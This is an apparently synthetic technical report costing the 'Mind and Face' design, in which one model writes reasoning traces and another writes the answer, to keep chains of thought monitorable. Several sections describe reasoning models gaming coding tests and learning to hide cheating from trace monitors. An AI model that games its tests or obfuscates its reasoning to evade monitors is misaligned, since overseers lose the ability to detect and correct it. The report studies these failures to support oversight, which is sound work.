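# The costs of using separate models for reasoning and for answers to keep chains of thought monitorable

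## What is separated, and what the costs are measured against

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. Most researchers call this working the "chain of thought"; this report uses "trace" for short. Developers read traces, mostly with the help of other models, to catch a system that is cheating at its task or planning something its users would not want. This works only while traces reveal such behavior, and training can make them less revealing. If a developer rewards a model for answers that look good, the model may learn to make its trace look good too.

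One proposed remedy is to use two models with separate weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The first, called the Mind, writes the trace. The second, the Face, reads the trace and writes the answer that users see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, proposed the arrangement under the name "Shoggoth and Face". AI researchers had adopted the shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, as a picture of a raw language model behind a friendly mask. Researchers who later tested a simplified version called it Mind and Face, which Kokotajlo agreed was clearer. He had expected companies to resist the idea because of its expense, though he said he had never tried to calculate it.

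### One stream of text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. The trace and the answer are therefore a single stream. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) shows how this works in gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. The model emits a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, writes its working, closes the channel, then emits another marker that opens a "final" channel and writes the answer. A parser, which is ordinary software outside the model, recognises the markers and sends the two parts to different places. So the border between trace and answer is a learned convention, and models sometimes don't follow it. Ronacher mentions older models that wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool when their reasoning mode was switched off.

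In a chatbot, the stream usually has one reasoning trace and one answer. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task, alternates between the two many times. It reasons, issues a command, gets the result, and reasons again. "Answer" therefore has to cover those commands as well as the final message.

Developers teach models to reason this way with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes an unusually simple reward for the first version, R1-Zero. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The accuracy score measured whether the response was correct, which a compiler could help check for programming problems. The format score rewarded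 the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. Neither score depended on the content of the reasoning. A few months earlier, OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). That model also learned to use its trace productively through large-scale reinforcement learning.

Under such a recipe, training rewards a trace only for the answer it leads to. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the trace to a model's activations, the internal numbers a network computes on the way to an output. Training shapes both through their contribution to the result, without direct supervision of either. Because the trace is not supervised directly, it may contain things that the rewards discourage in answers, including an intention to misbehave.

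Developers rarely use such a plain recipe. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek changed the procedure for the full R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on curated traces, then added a reward for language consistency to the accuracy and format rewards, and later fine-tuned again on selected samples of the model's own output. Each of these steps puts optimization pressure on the trace, meaning a training signal that makes some kinds of trace more likely than others. DeepSeek did this to make the text readable, not to conceal anything. R1's traces were under this mild pressure from the start, and whether it does any harm is an open question.

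A trace monitor is an automated system, usually another language model prompted for the task, that reads the trace and any other information the developer supplies and flags suspicious cases. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or call in a human. OpenAI describes such monitoring as useful in both training and deployment. It finds current traces generally easy to monitor but warns that this may not last. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from the information it receives.

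This is a weaker requirement than a full record of the model's computation, which no trace provides. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that traces will often meet it. On hard enough tasks, a model has to use the trace as working memory, because the common architecture has nowhere else to carry out a long chain of steps. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training can change that tendency more easily than the need for working memory.

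### The experiments of March 2025

People had worried about training pressure for several years before anyone tested it at a major developer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, reports two sets of experiments at OpenAI, on two different models, which are easy to confuse.

The first concerned a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, which OpenAI was then training on programming tasks. The model was given code and earned a reward when all the tests passed. It found two tricks that worked on almost every task. One used a bug to exit the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing framework skip them. Both left recognisable strings in the code, so the team could count each trick's uses with a simple text search and see how many each monitor had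 caught. Both monitors were GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, prompted to look for cheating.

The monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of the instances of the two cheats, and the monitor that also read the trace caught 95%. Most of the gap came from the early exit, where the rates were 40% and 93%. For the skipped tests, they were 80% and 97%. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was slightly lower with the trace (77% against 81%), but the team counted only the two known cheats as correct, so a flag on some other real misdeed would have counted as an error. Because the better monitor also saw the actions, the experiment measured what a trace adds to them and did not test a trace by itself.

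The second set of experiments tested the effect of using the monitor as a training signal. The team trained a weaker, non-frontier model in the same kind of environment, instructing it not to edit the tests but deliberately leaving it able to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one after they reversed the edits. This time the monitor read only the trace.

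When the reward didn't depend on the monitor, the model soon learned to cheat, and its traces showed this so clearly that halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The team then changed the reward so that an attempt had to pass the tests without being flagged by the monitor. The resulting model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than before. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall (the share of real cheats it caught) fell to near zero. This is called obfuscation, where the model keeps cheating but its trace no longer reveals it. In one published example, the model reasons through possible causes of a bug in its trace, then replaces the failing check with a line that does nothing.

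Early in training, the pressured model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. From about a quarter of the way through, more of the pressured model's cheats began to get past the monitor, which the team used to filter each model's solutions. The team could detect this change because it had built a task with a known cheat. A developer training on ordinary work would have seen a model that scored better and triggered the monitor less.

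There are good reasons not to read too much into this result. As the team points out, a monitor that had seen the edited test could have caught these cheats. Editing a test also takes so little thought that the model could do it without writing anything down, and more elaborate misbehaviour might be harder to carry out behind an innocent trace. Still, on the strength of this result, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advises developers not to apply strong optimization pressure directly to the traces of frontier models, and accepts that the unrestricted traces may then be unfit to show to users. Baker and colleagues call this sacrifice a monitorability tax.

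### How an answer's score reaches the trace

The advice covers only pressure applied directly to the trace. Developers still have to train the answer, which must follow usage policies and satisfy paying customers. The March 2025 experiments did not measure whether training the answer also changes the trace. Baker and colleagues raised the possibility because the same weights produce both texts, and Korbak and colleagues list it among the indirect pressures that might degrade monitorability. A change in the trace caused by rewards or penalties on the answer alone is called feedback spillover. Later trials with small models found it.

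A little notation makes clear why there are two routes for it, and why a second model closes only one of them. Call the prompt *x*, the trace *z* and the answer *y*. Suppose the developer gives the answer two scores: *R*<sub>task</sub> for being correct and *R*<sub>look</sub> for being presentable. Neither grader ever sees the trace. For a single model with weights θ, the simplest policy-gradient method (REINFORCE) changes the weights after each attempt in proportion to

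$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{look}})\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text, and each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. The scores determine how far to move. The first term in the brackets is for the trace and the second is for the answer.

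One way *R*<sub>look</sub> can affect the trace is through the second term. When *R*<sub>look</sub> multiplies this term, the weights shift to make presentable answers more likely. The same weights produce the trace, so a general tendency to write presentable text may appear there too. The strength of this effect presumably depends on how sharply the model distinguishes its trace from its answer, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from very small models to large ones.

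The other route is through the first term, and it would exist even if the model drew that distinction perfectly. Because the answer depends on the trace, *R*<sub>look</sub> makes traces more likely if they tend to be followed by more presentable answers.

Suppose, with assumed figures, that a model cheats on a programming task and always gets the full task score of 1. Its answer earns another point for appearance unless it mentions the cheat. If the reasoning trace describes the cheat, the answer mentions it half the time, so the average score is 1.5. If the trace omits the cheat, the answer mentions it one time in ten, so the average is 1.9. Training will favour the trace that omits the cheat, even though no grader has read either trace.

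Separation splits the update in two. With weights φ for the Mind and ψ for the Face:

$$\Delta\phi \propto (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{look}})\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x)$$

$$\Delta\psi \propto (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{look}})\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(y \mid x, z)$$

Whatever the Face learns about presentable prose now stays in ψ, and that closes the first route. The second is still open, because *R*<sub>look</sub> remains in the Mind's update. In the example the silent trace still earns 1.9 and the candid one 1.5. (The gap would close if the Face learned to leave the cheat out of every answer whatever the trace contained, but until then the Mind feels the pressure.) Reward targeting removes the offending term:

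$$\Delta\phi \propto R_{\text{task}}\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(z \mid x)$$

Both traces now earn 1 point, and the update has no reason to prefer either.

Reward targeting changes only the training procedure, so a developer can apply it to an ordinary single model and serve that model to users with no extra computation. It would close the second route but leave the first open. Nearly all of the added computation and delay therefore comes from the second set of weights, which protects only against the first route.

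Reward targeting also assumes that the developer can tell the two scores apart. This is easy for a mathematics problem, but much commercial use is more like a request to draft a difficult letter, where a person or a preference model (a model trained to predict people's ratings) may give a single rating that covers both substance and polish. In that case, the developer has no separate *R*<sub>look</sub> to leave out.

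Some pressures, such as a penalty for long traces, affect the Mind regardless of what happens on the answer's side. Korbak and colleagues think heavy reinforcement learning on results might also make traces drift slowly away from readable English, though OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found no meaningful loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the frontier scale of the time. If traces stay readable under ordinary training, separating the models has less benefit.

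Developers also sometimes train against the chain of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several cases. In the most recent, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error had gone unnoticed during the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A second model would not protect the trace if a grader read it by accident and that grader's score still entered the Mind's update. Reward targeting would protect it, provided the error affected only the appearance score.

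### Four arrangements that look alike

Discussions of "hidden reasoning" tend to group together several designs that differ in where training signals are applied. Users can't easily tell how many models were involved or which one wrote what.

In the simplest design, one model writes both the trace and the answer, both scores train its weights, and the user sees the trace. If the people who rate answers can also read the traces, their ratings will partly reflect the traces, which adds another source of pressure to the two routes above. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern, declining to recommend visible traces because a developer who publishes them has legal and reputational motives to make them look safe.

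Hiding the trace removes most or all of that motive, but it doesn't reduce spillover. One model still writes both the trace and the answer, and both scores train its weights, so the equation for the single model applies unchanged.

Many developers add a summarizer, a model that rewrites the trace for users. With o1, OpenAI withheld the raw trace and displayed a model-generated summary. It also taught o1 to carry useful ideas from the trace into its answers. Adding a summarizer does not separate reasoning from answering, because the same model still writes both the trace and the answer, and every score on the answer trains the weights that produce traces. This is the design people most often mistake for separation, since a second model stands between the trace and the reader. Developers can use scores for the summary alone to train only the summarizer. But Baker and colleagues point out that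 if users choose between two outputs after reading the summaries, and the summaries sway their choice, the preference puts some pressure on the traces.

A different set of weights writes the answer only in full separation. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the Mind reasons to a conclusion, and the Face turns the trace and the conclusion into something that people will rate highly. He also allowed for a third model, a summarizer. The Face's answers need not be more candid than a single model's, and may well be less candid. This is acceptable in the arrangement because a monitor can read the evidence in the trace.

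| Arrangement | Writer of the answer | Weights that the correctness score trains | Weights that the appearance score trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trace | The model that wrote the trace | That model's | That model's, with ratings that may also reflect the trace |
| Hidden trace, same model answers | The model that wrote the trace | That model's | That model's |
| Hidden trace with summarizer | The model that wrote the trace | That model's | That model's; scores for the summary alone train the summarizer |
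| Full separation | The Face | The Mind's and the Face's | The Face's, and also the Mind's unless the developer uses reward targeting |

The second row is the single-model baseline, in which one model the same size as the Mind writes a hidden, ungraded trace and then its own answer. An extra cost of separation is any spending or loss of performance beyond this baseline. A monitor costs the same under either design, so it isn't an extra cost, and neither is a summarizer if the developer would run one anyway.

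A fair comparison of performance also requires the single model and the separated pair to have the same tasks, the same scoring of answers and the same amount of training. Otherwise, the difference between them will reflect the training as much as the separation. Comparing an ordinary single model with a Mind and Face that use reward targeting changes two things at once, so a fair test of the second set of weights needs a single model that also uses reward targeting.

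## Estimating the extra computation, memory and delay

Only one measurement of what a Face costs seems to exist, and it comes from training runs on a small model. The rest is arithmetic, which needs five quantities. Three are lengths in tokens: *p* for the prompt, *r* for the trace and *a* for the answer. The other two are the sizes of the Mind and the Face, *M* and *F*, counted in active parameters, the weights a model uses for any one token. (Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights at a time.)

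### Counting operations

For every token it processes, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The figure is the same whether the model is reading the token or writing it. It leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it, which grows more expensive as the text gets longer. On this basis the single-model baseline costs

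$$C_{\text{single}} \approx 2M(p+r+a)$$

With separation, the Mind stops once it has written the trace. The Face has to read the prompt and the trace before it can write anything:

$$C_{\text{separate}} \approx 2M(p+r) + 2F(p+r+a)$$

So the Mind is spared the answer, and the Face repeats everything else. If the two models are the same size, the ratio of the costs is

$$\frac{C_{\text{separate}}}{C_{\text{single}}} = 2 - \frac{a}{p+r+a}$$

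which is always below 2. A simpler argument gives the same limit. It comes from the discussion of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, by lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025), the forum post that reported the first trials of Mind and Face. A developer could run both models side by side on every token, keeping the Mind's output during the trace and the Face's during the answer. That costs exactly two baselines whatever one counts, so the bound survives when attention is included. The team expected the true figure to be lower.

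A smaller Face changes the picture. Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even size:

$$\frac{F}{M} = \frac{a}{p+r+a}$$

In words, the Face adds no operations if its size relative to the Mind equals the answer's share of all the tokens.

This estimate assumes a prompt of 1,000 tokens, a trace of 8,000 and an answer of 1,000. The trace length is plausible, since Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide recommends starting with a reasoning budget near 1,024 tokens for simple tasks and 16,000 or more for complex ones, and notes that a model may stop well short of its budget. The baseline processes 10,000 tokens. The Mind processes 9,000 and the Face 10,000, so two models of equal size need 1.9 times the baseline's computation. If the Face is a tenth of the Mind's size, its 10,000 tokens take as much computation as 1,000 of the Mind's, and the total equals the baseline. This saving depends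 on the Face having the easier job, as lukemarks and colleagues supposed. The next section covers how much accuracy a small Face gives up.

### From operations to money

Reading a token takes as many operations as writing one, but writing uses the hardware less efficiently. When a model reads existing text (prefill), it processes thousands of tokens in parallel, so it fetches its weights from memory once for all of them. When it writes (decoding), it produces one token at a time, and for each one it fetches the weights again, along with the KV cache, its stored intermediate results for the text so far. *PrefillShare* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that computing power limits prefill and memory access limits decoding. Servers narrow the gap by decoding for many users at once, but writing a token still takes more hardware time than reading one, and nearly all of the Face's extra work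 is reading.

Price lists give a rough idea of how much more it costs to write tokens than to read them. Anthropic charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Claude Sonnet 5, and bills reasoning traces as written text, according to its *Thinking* guide. The five-to-one ratio is more useful than the prices themselves, which are a poor guide to absolute cost because they include profit and commercial judgement.

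At those prices the baseline in the worked case costs 9.2 cents, almost all of it for the 9,000 tokens written. With separation, the Mind costs 8.2 cents and an equal Face 2.8 cents, for a total of 11.0. That is about 20% more than the baseline, where the operation count suggested 90%. If *w* is the price of a written token divided by that of a read one, the premium for an equal Face is

$$\frac{p+r}{p+w(r+a)}$$

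and the Face breaks even when its price relative to the Mind's is *wa*/(*p*+*r*+*wa*), which here is 36%. The next table applies both methods to four kinds of request. The token counts are assumed, *w* is 5, and everything else is calculated.

| Request (prompt / trace / answer) | Operations with an equal Face | Price with an equal Face | Break-even size of the Face | Break-even price of the Face |
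|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question (1,000 / 1,000 / 500) | 1.80 × baseline | 1.24 × baseline | 20% of the Mind | 56% of the Mind |
| Worked case (1,000 / 8,000 / 1,000) | 1.90 | 1.20 | 10% | 36% |
| Hard problem (1,000 / 32,000 / 1,000) | 1.97 | 1.20 | 3% | 13% |
| Long document (100,000 / 8,000 / 1,000) | 1.99 | 1.74 | 1% | 4% |

The premium is higher for long prompts than for long traces. A longer trace gives the Face more to read, but it also gives the Mind more to write, at five times the price of reading, so the premium settles near 20%. A single model reads a long document cheaply and only once, whereas the two-model setup makes the Face read it again. If users ask several questions about the same document, both models can keep it in their caches. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the reading price for cached text, which cuts the premium on later questions from 74% to about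 33%.

At current model prices, a separate Face could break even on some of these requests. Anthropic's published discounts and prices for cached text imply reading prices of $8 per million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $2 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If their writing prices have the same ratio, Sonnet as the Face would cost a quarter as much per token as Fable as the Mind. The worked case would then cost about 3% less than the baseline, and the hard problem about 3% more. Nobody has trained Sonnet as a Face for Fable, so this shows only that a developer may already have a suitably priced model.

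### Memory for a second set of weights

Neither formula includes the memory that holds the Face's weights. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, ran Llama 3.3 70B on four GPUs with 320 GB in total. After loading the weights, they had room for a KV cache of about 408,000 tokens, enough for some 40 simultaneous requests of the length in the worked case. A second model of the same size would reduce the memory left for caches from 180 GB to at most 40 GB, which the two models would have to share. A Face with 7 billion parameters would add only 14 GB.

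For mixtures of experts, the saving in memory can be much smaller than the saving in operations, because the machine must hold every weight, including those that are inactive for a given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters per token. It would need about as few operations per token as a very small Face, but would take up about 60 GB of memory.

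The extra memory for a second model matters less at large scale. A large service already runs many copies of its model on many machines, and can put the Face on separate machines. It needs only enough of them to handle the Face's share of the work, so adding a second model doesn't require doubling the fleet. If those machines stay busy, the price per token already includes their memory. A company that runs one model on one server has to pay for the memory to hold the second set of weights even when few requests come in.

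### Delay before the answer starts

Suppose that both models read 10,000 tokens per second and write 100 per second. In the worked case, a single model reads the prompt in 0.1 seconds and writes the trace in 80 seconds, so its answer begins after 80.1 seconds. A Face that waits for the trace to finish must then read the prompt and trace, 9,000 tokens in total, which adds 0.9 seconds, or about 1%, to the user's wait.

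The Face doesn't have to wait for the Mind to finish, however. In ordinary language models, a token's entries in the KV cache depend only on the tokens before it and, as Li and colleagues note, do not change as the text continues. The Face can therefore read the prompt as soon as it arrives and the trace in pieces as the Mind writes it. If the pieces are 500 tokens long, the Mind needs five seconds to write each one and the Face needs about 0.05 seconds to read it. Only the last piece is left to read when the trace ends, so the added delay is also about 0.05 seconds. Reading early saves the most time with the long document, where a Face that waited would need almost 11 seconds to catch up.

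The Face gets its head start by reading in small pieces, which uses the hardware less efficiently because each piece requires another pass through the weights. Starting early also means that the Face's cache takes up memory during the 80 seconds when it has nothing to write. A developer could choose longer pieces when servers are busy.

The estimate of 0.9 seconds is most likely to be wrong when servers are busy. Woo and colleagues point out that when a server reads new text for one request, it can delay the writing of answers to others. Large operators can avoid this by reading and writing on separate machines. Li and colleagues measured a related delay on a heavily loaded server, where requests that had to read their context again began to queue at prompts as short as 512 tokens, while requests that could reuse existing results did not. However, a small Face writes faster than the Mind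 would have. If it writes twice as fast, it finishes the 1,000-token answer five seconds sooner, which more than makes up for the time it spent reading.

### Agents

With an agent, the handover between the two models may happen dozens of times. Consider a run of 50 turns, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the record: 600 of trace, 100 of command and 300 of output from a tool. Suppose the Face writes the commands, so that it has to be up to date at every turn. If it keeps its cache, it reads only what is new, 50,000 tokens over the whole run. If it starts from the beginning each time, it reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000:

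$$1{,}000 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 1{,}275{,}000$$

At 10,000 tokens per second, that is 5 seconds versus more than two minutes. The models spend 350 seconds writing in either case.

Rereading also invalidates the twofold bound, which assumes that the Face processes each token once. With equal models and a Face that rereads everything, the run takes about 26 times as many operations as the baseline. Keeping the cache reduces this to 2.0 times, slightly more than in the single-answer case, because the Mind has to read the Face's commands before it can continue.

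When a request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the same model can reuse the results it cached. *CachePrune* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini service all do this in production with no loss of accuracy, because the reused entries are identical to what the model would recompute. But Anthropic charges 1.25 times the reading price to store text for five minutes, and a tenth of the reading price each time a later request uses it. These charges add up for both models over 50 turns. The table gives rough totals at the Sonnet 5 prices, excluding the final message, which costs about the same to write under every arrangement.

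| Who writes the commands | Tokens the Face reads | Approximate price of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | none | $0.72 |
| The Mind; the Face writes only the final message | 50,000, once | $0.82 |
| The Face, keeping its cache | 50,000, spread over the run | $1.09 |
| The Face, rereading everything | 1,275,000 | $3.27 |

The overhead is therefore about 14% if the Mind writes the commands, about 50% if the Face writes them and keeps its cache, and about 350% if the Face loses its cache at every turn. A real run could fall between the last two figures if the Face loses its cache at only some turns. A five-minute cache expires if a tool takes ten minutes to respond. Servers also evict stored results when memory runs short, and Woo and colleagues note that this happens sooner when several models each keep a cache of the same text.

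Deleting an early trace from the Face's record also forces the Face to reread everything after it, because a stored result is valid only if everything before it is unchanged. Some developers delete the traces of earlier exchanges to save space, as Anthropic did with its older models. With its newer models, Anthropic keeps the traces and bills them as text the model reads.

Letting the Mind write the commands adds less overhead but removes part of the protection, because the same weights then produce both the trace and the commands. This matters little if the developer scores commands only by whether the task succeeds. But if the developer also penalizes commands that look suspicious, that penalty trains the Mind's weights, and pressure can again reach the trace by the first route. Companies that deploy agents have obvious reasons to train them not to issue alarming commands. If the Face writes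 the commands, this training affects only the Face, but every step of the task then depends on the Face's competence.

### The measured figure, and what developers already pay for

The 30% figure sometimes cited in discussions of Mind and Face comes from a task of this kind. In the experiment by lukemarks and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model had access to a terminal and submitted its answers by running a script. A judge model penalized it for mentioning that it had read the script's code. When the team used two models of equal size and did not try to make the setup efficient, training took 30% longer for the same number of episodes.

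The 30% increase in training time isn't an estimate for serving users, because a training run also spends time scoring attempts and updating weights, and these don't grow in the same way as the reading and writing. It also measures only elapsed time, so if the second model required more GPUs, total GPU time rose by more than 30%. Still, an unoptimized implementation stayed well below the twofold bound. The team hoped to reduce the increase with a smaller Face or some optimization, and planned to look into both with larger models.

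Memory is also tightest during training, since each model that learns needs space for its gradients and optimizer state as well as its weights. One reader who tried to reproduce an experiment from *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, the team's follow-up paper, found that a 32 GB GPU was too small even without the second model.

In the discussion of the research note, Kokotajlo suggested that companies might accept the overhead. As he understood it, OpenAI and Anthropic show users summaries written by a separate model instead of the raw traces. A company willing to do that might also be willing to have a separate model write the answer.

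According to Anthropic's documentation, a different model from the one the customer chose summarizes the reasoning trace, with "minimal added latency". The summaries can reach the user before the trace is finished, so Anthropic can already send traces to a second model as they are generated. Anthropic charges customers for the full trace but not for the summary, which suggests that summarizing costs little enough for the company to absorb.

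A developer that runs a summarizer has already done the engineering for a Face, but this is weaker evidence that the Face would add little computation. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models leave out the summary unless the customer asks for it, so the summarizer may not run on most requests. A summarizer can also process a trace piece by piece without ever holding all of it, while the Face needs the whole trace and the prompt. If the developer keeps the summarizer and adds a Face, as in Kokotajlo's own sketch with three models, all of the Face's computation is new. The developer would save more computation if the Face took over the summarizer's work, because one set of weights could read the trace once and use the same cache to write the summary and then the answer.

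### Reusing the Mind's cache

Most of the Face's computation goes into reading text that the Mind has already processed. The Mind has stored its results for those tokens, but the Face normally can't use them. The stored results are keys and values, two lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token by multiplying its internal representation of the token by matrices of weights. Models with different weights compute different keys and values for the same text, even if they have the same design.

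A developer could pass one model's cache to the other and accept some errors. *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested this with successive versions of the same models, including two releases of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The newer version answered questions about texts using the older version's cache. On three sets of questions about long texts, the first token arrived 2.1 to 5.1 times sooner. On a fourth set, with shorter texts, loading the cache took longer than processing the text from scratch. Accuracy stayed about the same on one of the three long sets and fell by 3 and 7 points on the other two, on a 100-point scale.

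Results varied widely across other pairs of models. When asked to find one item in a 32,000-token text, the newest DeepSeek pair did as well with the borrowed cache as with its own, while a smaller Qwen model dropped from 55% to 13%. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also found both gains and losses across five pairs of related models. If the Face started as a copy of the Mind, the two would presumably resemble these pairs at first, but less so as the Face's training went on.

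Training the Face to read the Mind's cache works better. Woo and colleagues froze one model, let it process the prompt, and trained a second to write answers from the frozen model's cache. On mathematics, programming and tool use, the pair scored within about one percentage point of a model trained in the ordinary way. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pair solved 71.4% of a standard set of school mathematics problems, against 71.3% for the ordinary model. Without the training, accuracy collapsed as more of the cache came from the other model. In a simulated service with four agents, sharing the cache doubled throughput and cut the delay for the slowest requests by a factor of up to 4.5. If a Mind and a Face of equal size could share a cache in this way, the Face would not have to reread what the Mind had already processed, and the operation count would fall back to the baseline's. The developer would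 still need memory for two full sets of weights.

An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a larger model's behaviour without altering the model's own weights, can remove most of that overhead too. An ordinary adapter changes how the model processes the whole text, which makes the existing cache useless. *Activated LoRA* (2025) introduced a kind that takes effect only after a chosen point. Before that point, the adapted model and the original compute identical keys and values, so the adapter can reuse the cache without any error. A developer could let the Mind write the trace and then switch on an adapter to write the answer.

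Li and colleagues built a server for such adapters and tested it on a sequence very close to this one, in which the base model writes a response to a prompt, and the adapter reads both and adds a short text. At best, the delay was 58 times lower than with ordinary adapters for the whole request and more than 100 times lower for the first token. Both figures come from prompts of about 65,000 tokens and outputs of only 16, so a Face that wrote a full answer would gain much less. The saving was just as large for text the base model had written as for text it had read, which matters here because the base model writes the trace. The team filled the adapters with random numbers, so the experiment measured only speed. In earlier tests that they describe, adapters of this kind came close to ordinary ones in quality. They did slightly worse on complex tasks, such as those with longer outputs, which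 would include writing the answer.

At the list prices used earlier, reusing the Mind's cache for the Face would cut the premium in the worked case from 20% to about 2%. In an agent, the Mind would still have to read the adapter's output before continuing, but this should add little because commands are short.

Reusing caches requires some maintenance, because developers update their models often and a cache changes whenever the weights behind it change. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) compared eleven ways of repairing or compressing reused caches. Most of the repairs worked almost as well when a different version of the model had written the cache. The one that relied on a trained adapter got significantly worse in 12 of 18 tests, and retraining it for each new version took about 20 GPU-hours with an 8-billion-parameter model. That is much less computation than training a reasoning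 model takes. But if the Mind and the Face learn at the same time, every update to the Mind's weights changes the cache that the Face is learning to read.

### What sharing does to the protection

It might seem that a Face made of the Mind's own weights plus an adapter is no longer separate. For feedback spillover, however, what counts is which weights the appearance score trains. With reward targeting, the Mind's weights φ follow the same update as before, and the adapter's weights δ follow

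$$\Delta\delta \propto (R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{look}})\,\nabla_\delta \log \pi_{\phi,\delta}(y \mid x, z)$$

The answer depends on both φ and δ, but the appearance score updates only δ. In principle, this keeps the first route closed even though the two models share almost all their weights. The developer has to keep to this rule throughout. The problem would return if the developer let the answer's score adjust the shared weights a little to recover some quality, or merged the adapter into the base model and trained the next Mind from the result. These mistakes are harder to make when the two models share no weights.

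Sharing a cache also raises a problem unrelated to training signals. When the Face receives only text, everything it gets from the Mind is in the trace, where a monitor can read it. A cache holds the Mind's internal results from processing that text, and these can influence the Face in ways the words don't show. Tao and colleagues gave a base model, which had no training to follow instructions, a text to search and a request to reply with one item from it. The model usually restated the question, and scored zero. When they replaced its cache for the same text with one from the trained version of the model, it scored 91%, although its weights and the words were unchanged. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) deliberately uses the cache to pass meaning from one model to another.

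A shared cache is no worse than the baseline in this respect, because a single model also writes its answer from the internal results behind its own trace. But it loses a benefit of having the Face read plain text. If the Mind can pass on its conclusions only in words, its trace has to include whatever the Face will need, and leaving out an important step should lead to worse answers. A shared cache weakens this incentive to keep the trace complete. The studies of cache sharing measured speed and accuracy but not whether traces stayed informative, so the size of this loss is unknown. In the worked case, the developer would be accepting it to save about 18% of the baseline's price.

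## Measuring what is lost when a different model writes the answer

The prices in the previous section assume that the Face writes answers as good as the Mind's own. If it doesn't, the developer also gets more wrong answers and failed tasks, and this loss is much harder to calculate. Only one team seems to have trained a Mind and a Face together and published the results. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments in which one model answers from another's trace, and from coding tools that use different models for planning and editing.

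### Why the Face can do worse

A single model answers using both its internal results and the text of its trace, but the Face has only the text. It may therefore miss something the Mind worked out but never wrote down.

The text of a reasoning trace has a large effect on the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then planted a sentence in the trace giving a reason to leave out an obvious candidate, such as Einstein. Without the sentence, the models named the expected item more than 99% of the time. With it, that share fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. Because the same model wrote the trace and the answer in every case, the experiment does not show that a different model would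 follow the text equally well.

The Face may also misread the trace. Traces often skip steps and include abandoned attempts, and ordinary training rewards them only for helping the model that wrote them. *CoT-X* (2025) tested all 64 pairings of eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams, with one model answering from a shortened version of the other's trace. Pairs from the same family did best, and the smallest answering models were the most sensitive to the quality and format of the shortened traces. Building the Face from the same base model as the Mind should therefore reduce the loss.

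Sometimes the Mind works out how to do a task but leaves much of the work to the Face. For example, it may work out how to repair a program without writing the code. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), one model broke a task into steps and another carried them out, and enlarging the second model raised accuracy more than enlarging the first. On tasks like these, a small Face uses less computation but is less accurate.

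Training the two models together can slow the Mind's learning, because its reward depends on answers that the Face writes. A good trace earns no reward if the Face gets the answer wrong. Suppose, with assumed figures, that when the Mind answers for itself, a sound trace leads to a correct answer 95% of the time and a flawed trace 10% of the time. That 85-point difference pushes the Mind towards sound traces. If an untrained Face gets only 60% right from sound traces and still gets 10% right from flawed ones, the difference shrinks to 50 points, and the Mind learns more slowly from the same number of attempts. The Face also has to learn to read traces whose style keeps changing. *CoDA* (2025), a paper on agents that separate planning from execution, describes a related problem in earlier systems. Their developers often designed the planner and executor separately and could not optimize them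 as one system, which can leave the executor unable to follow the plan.

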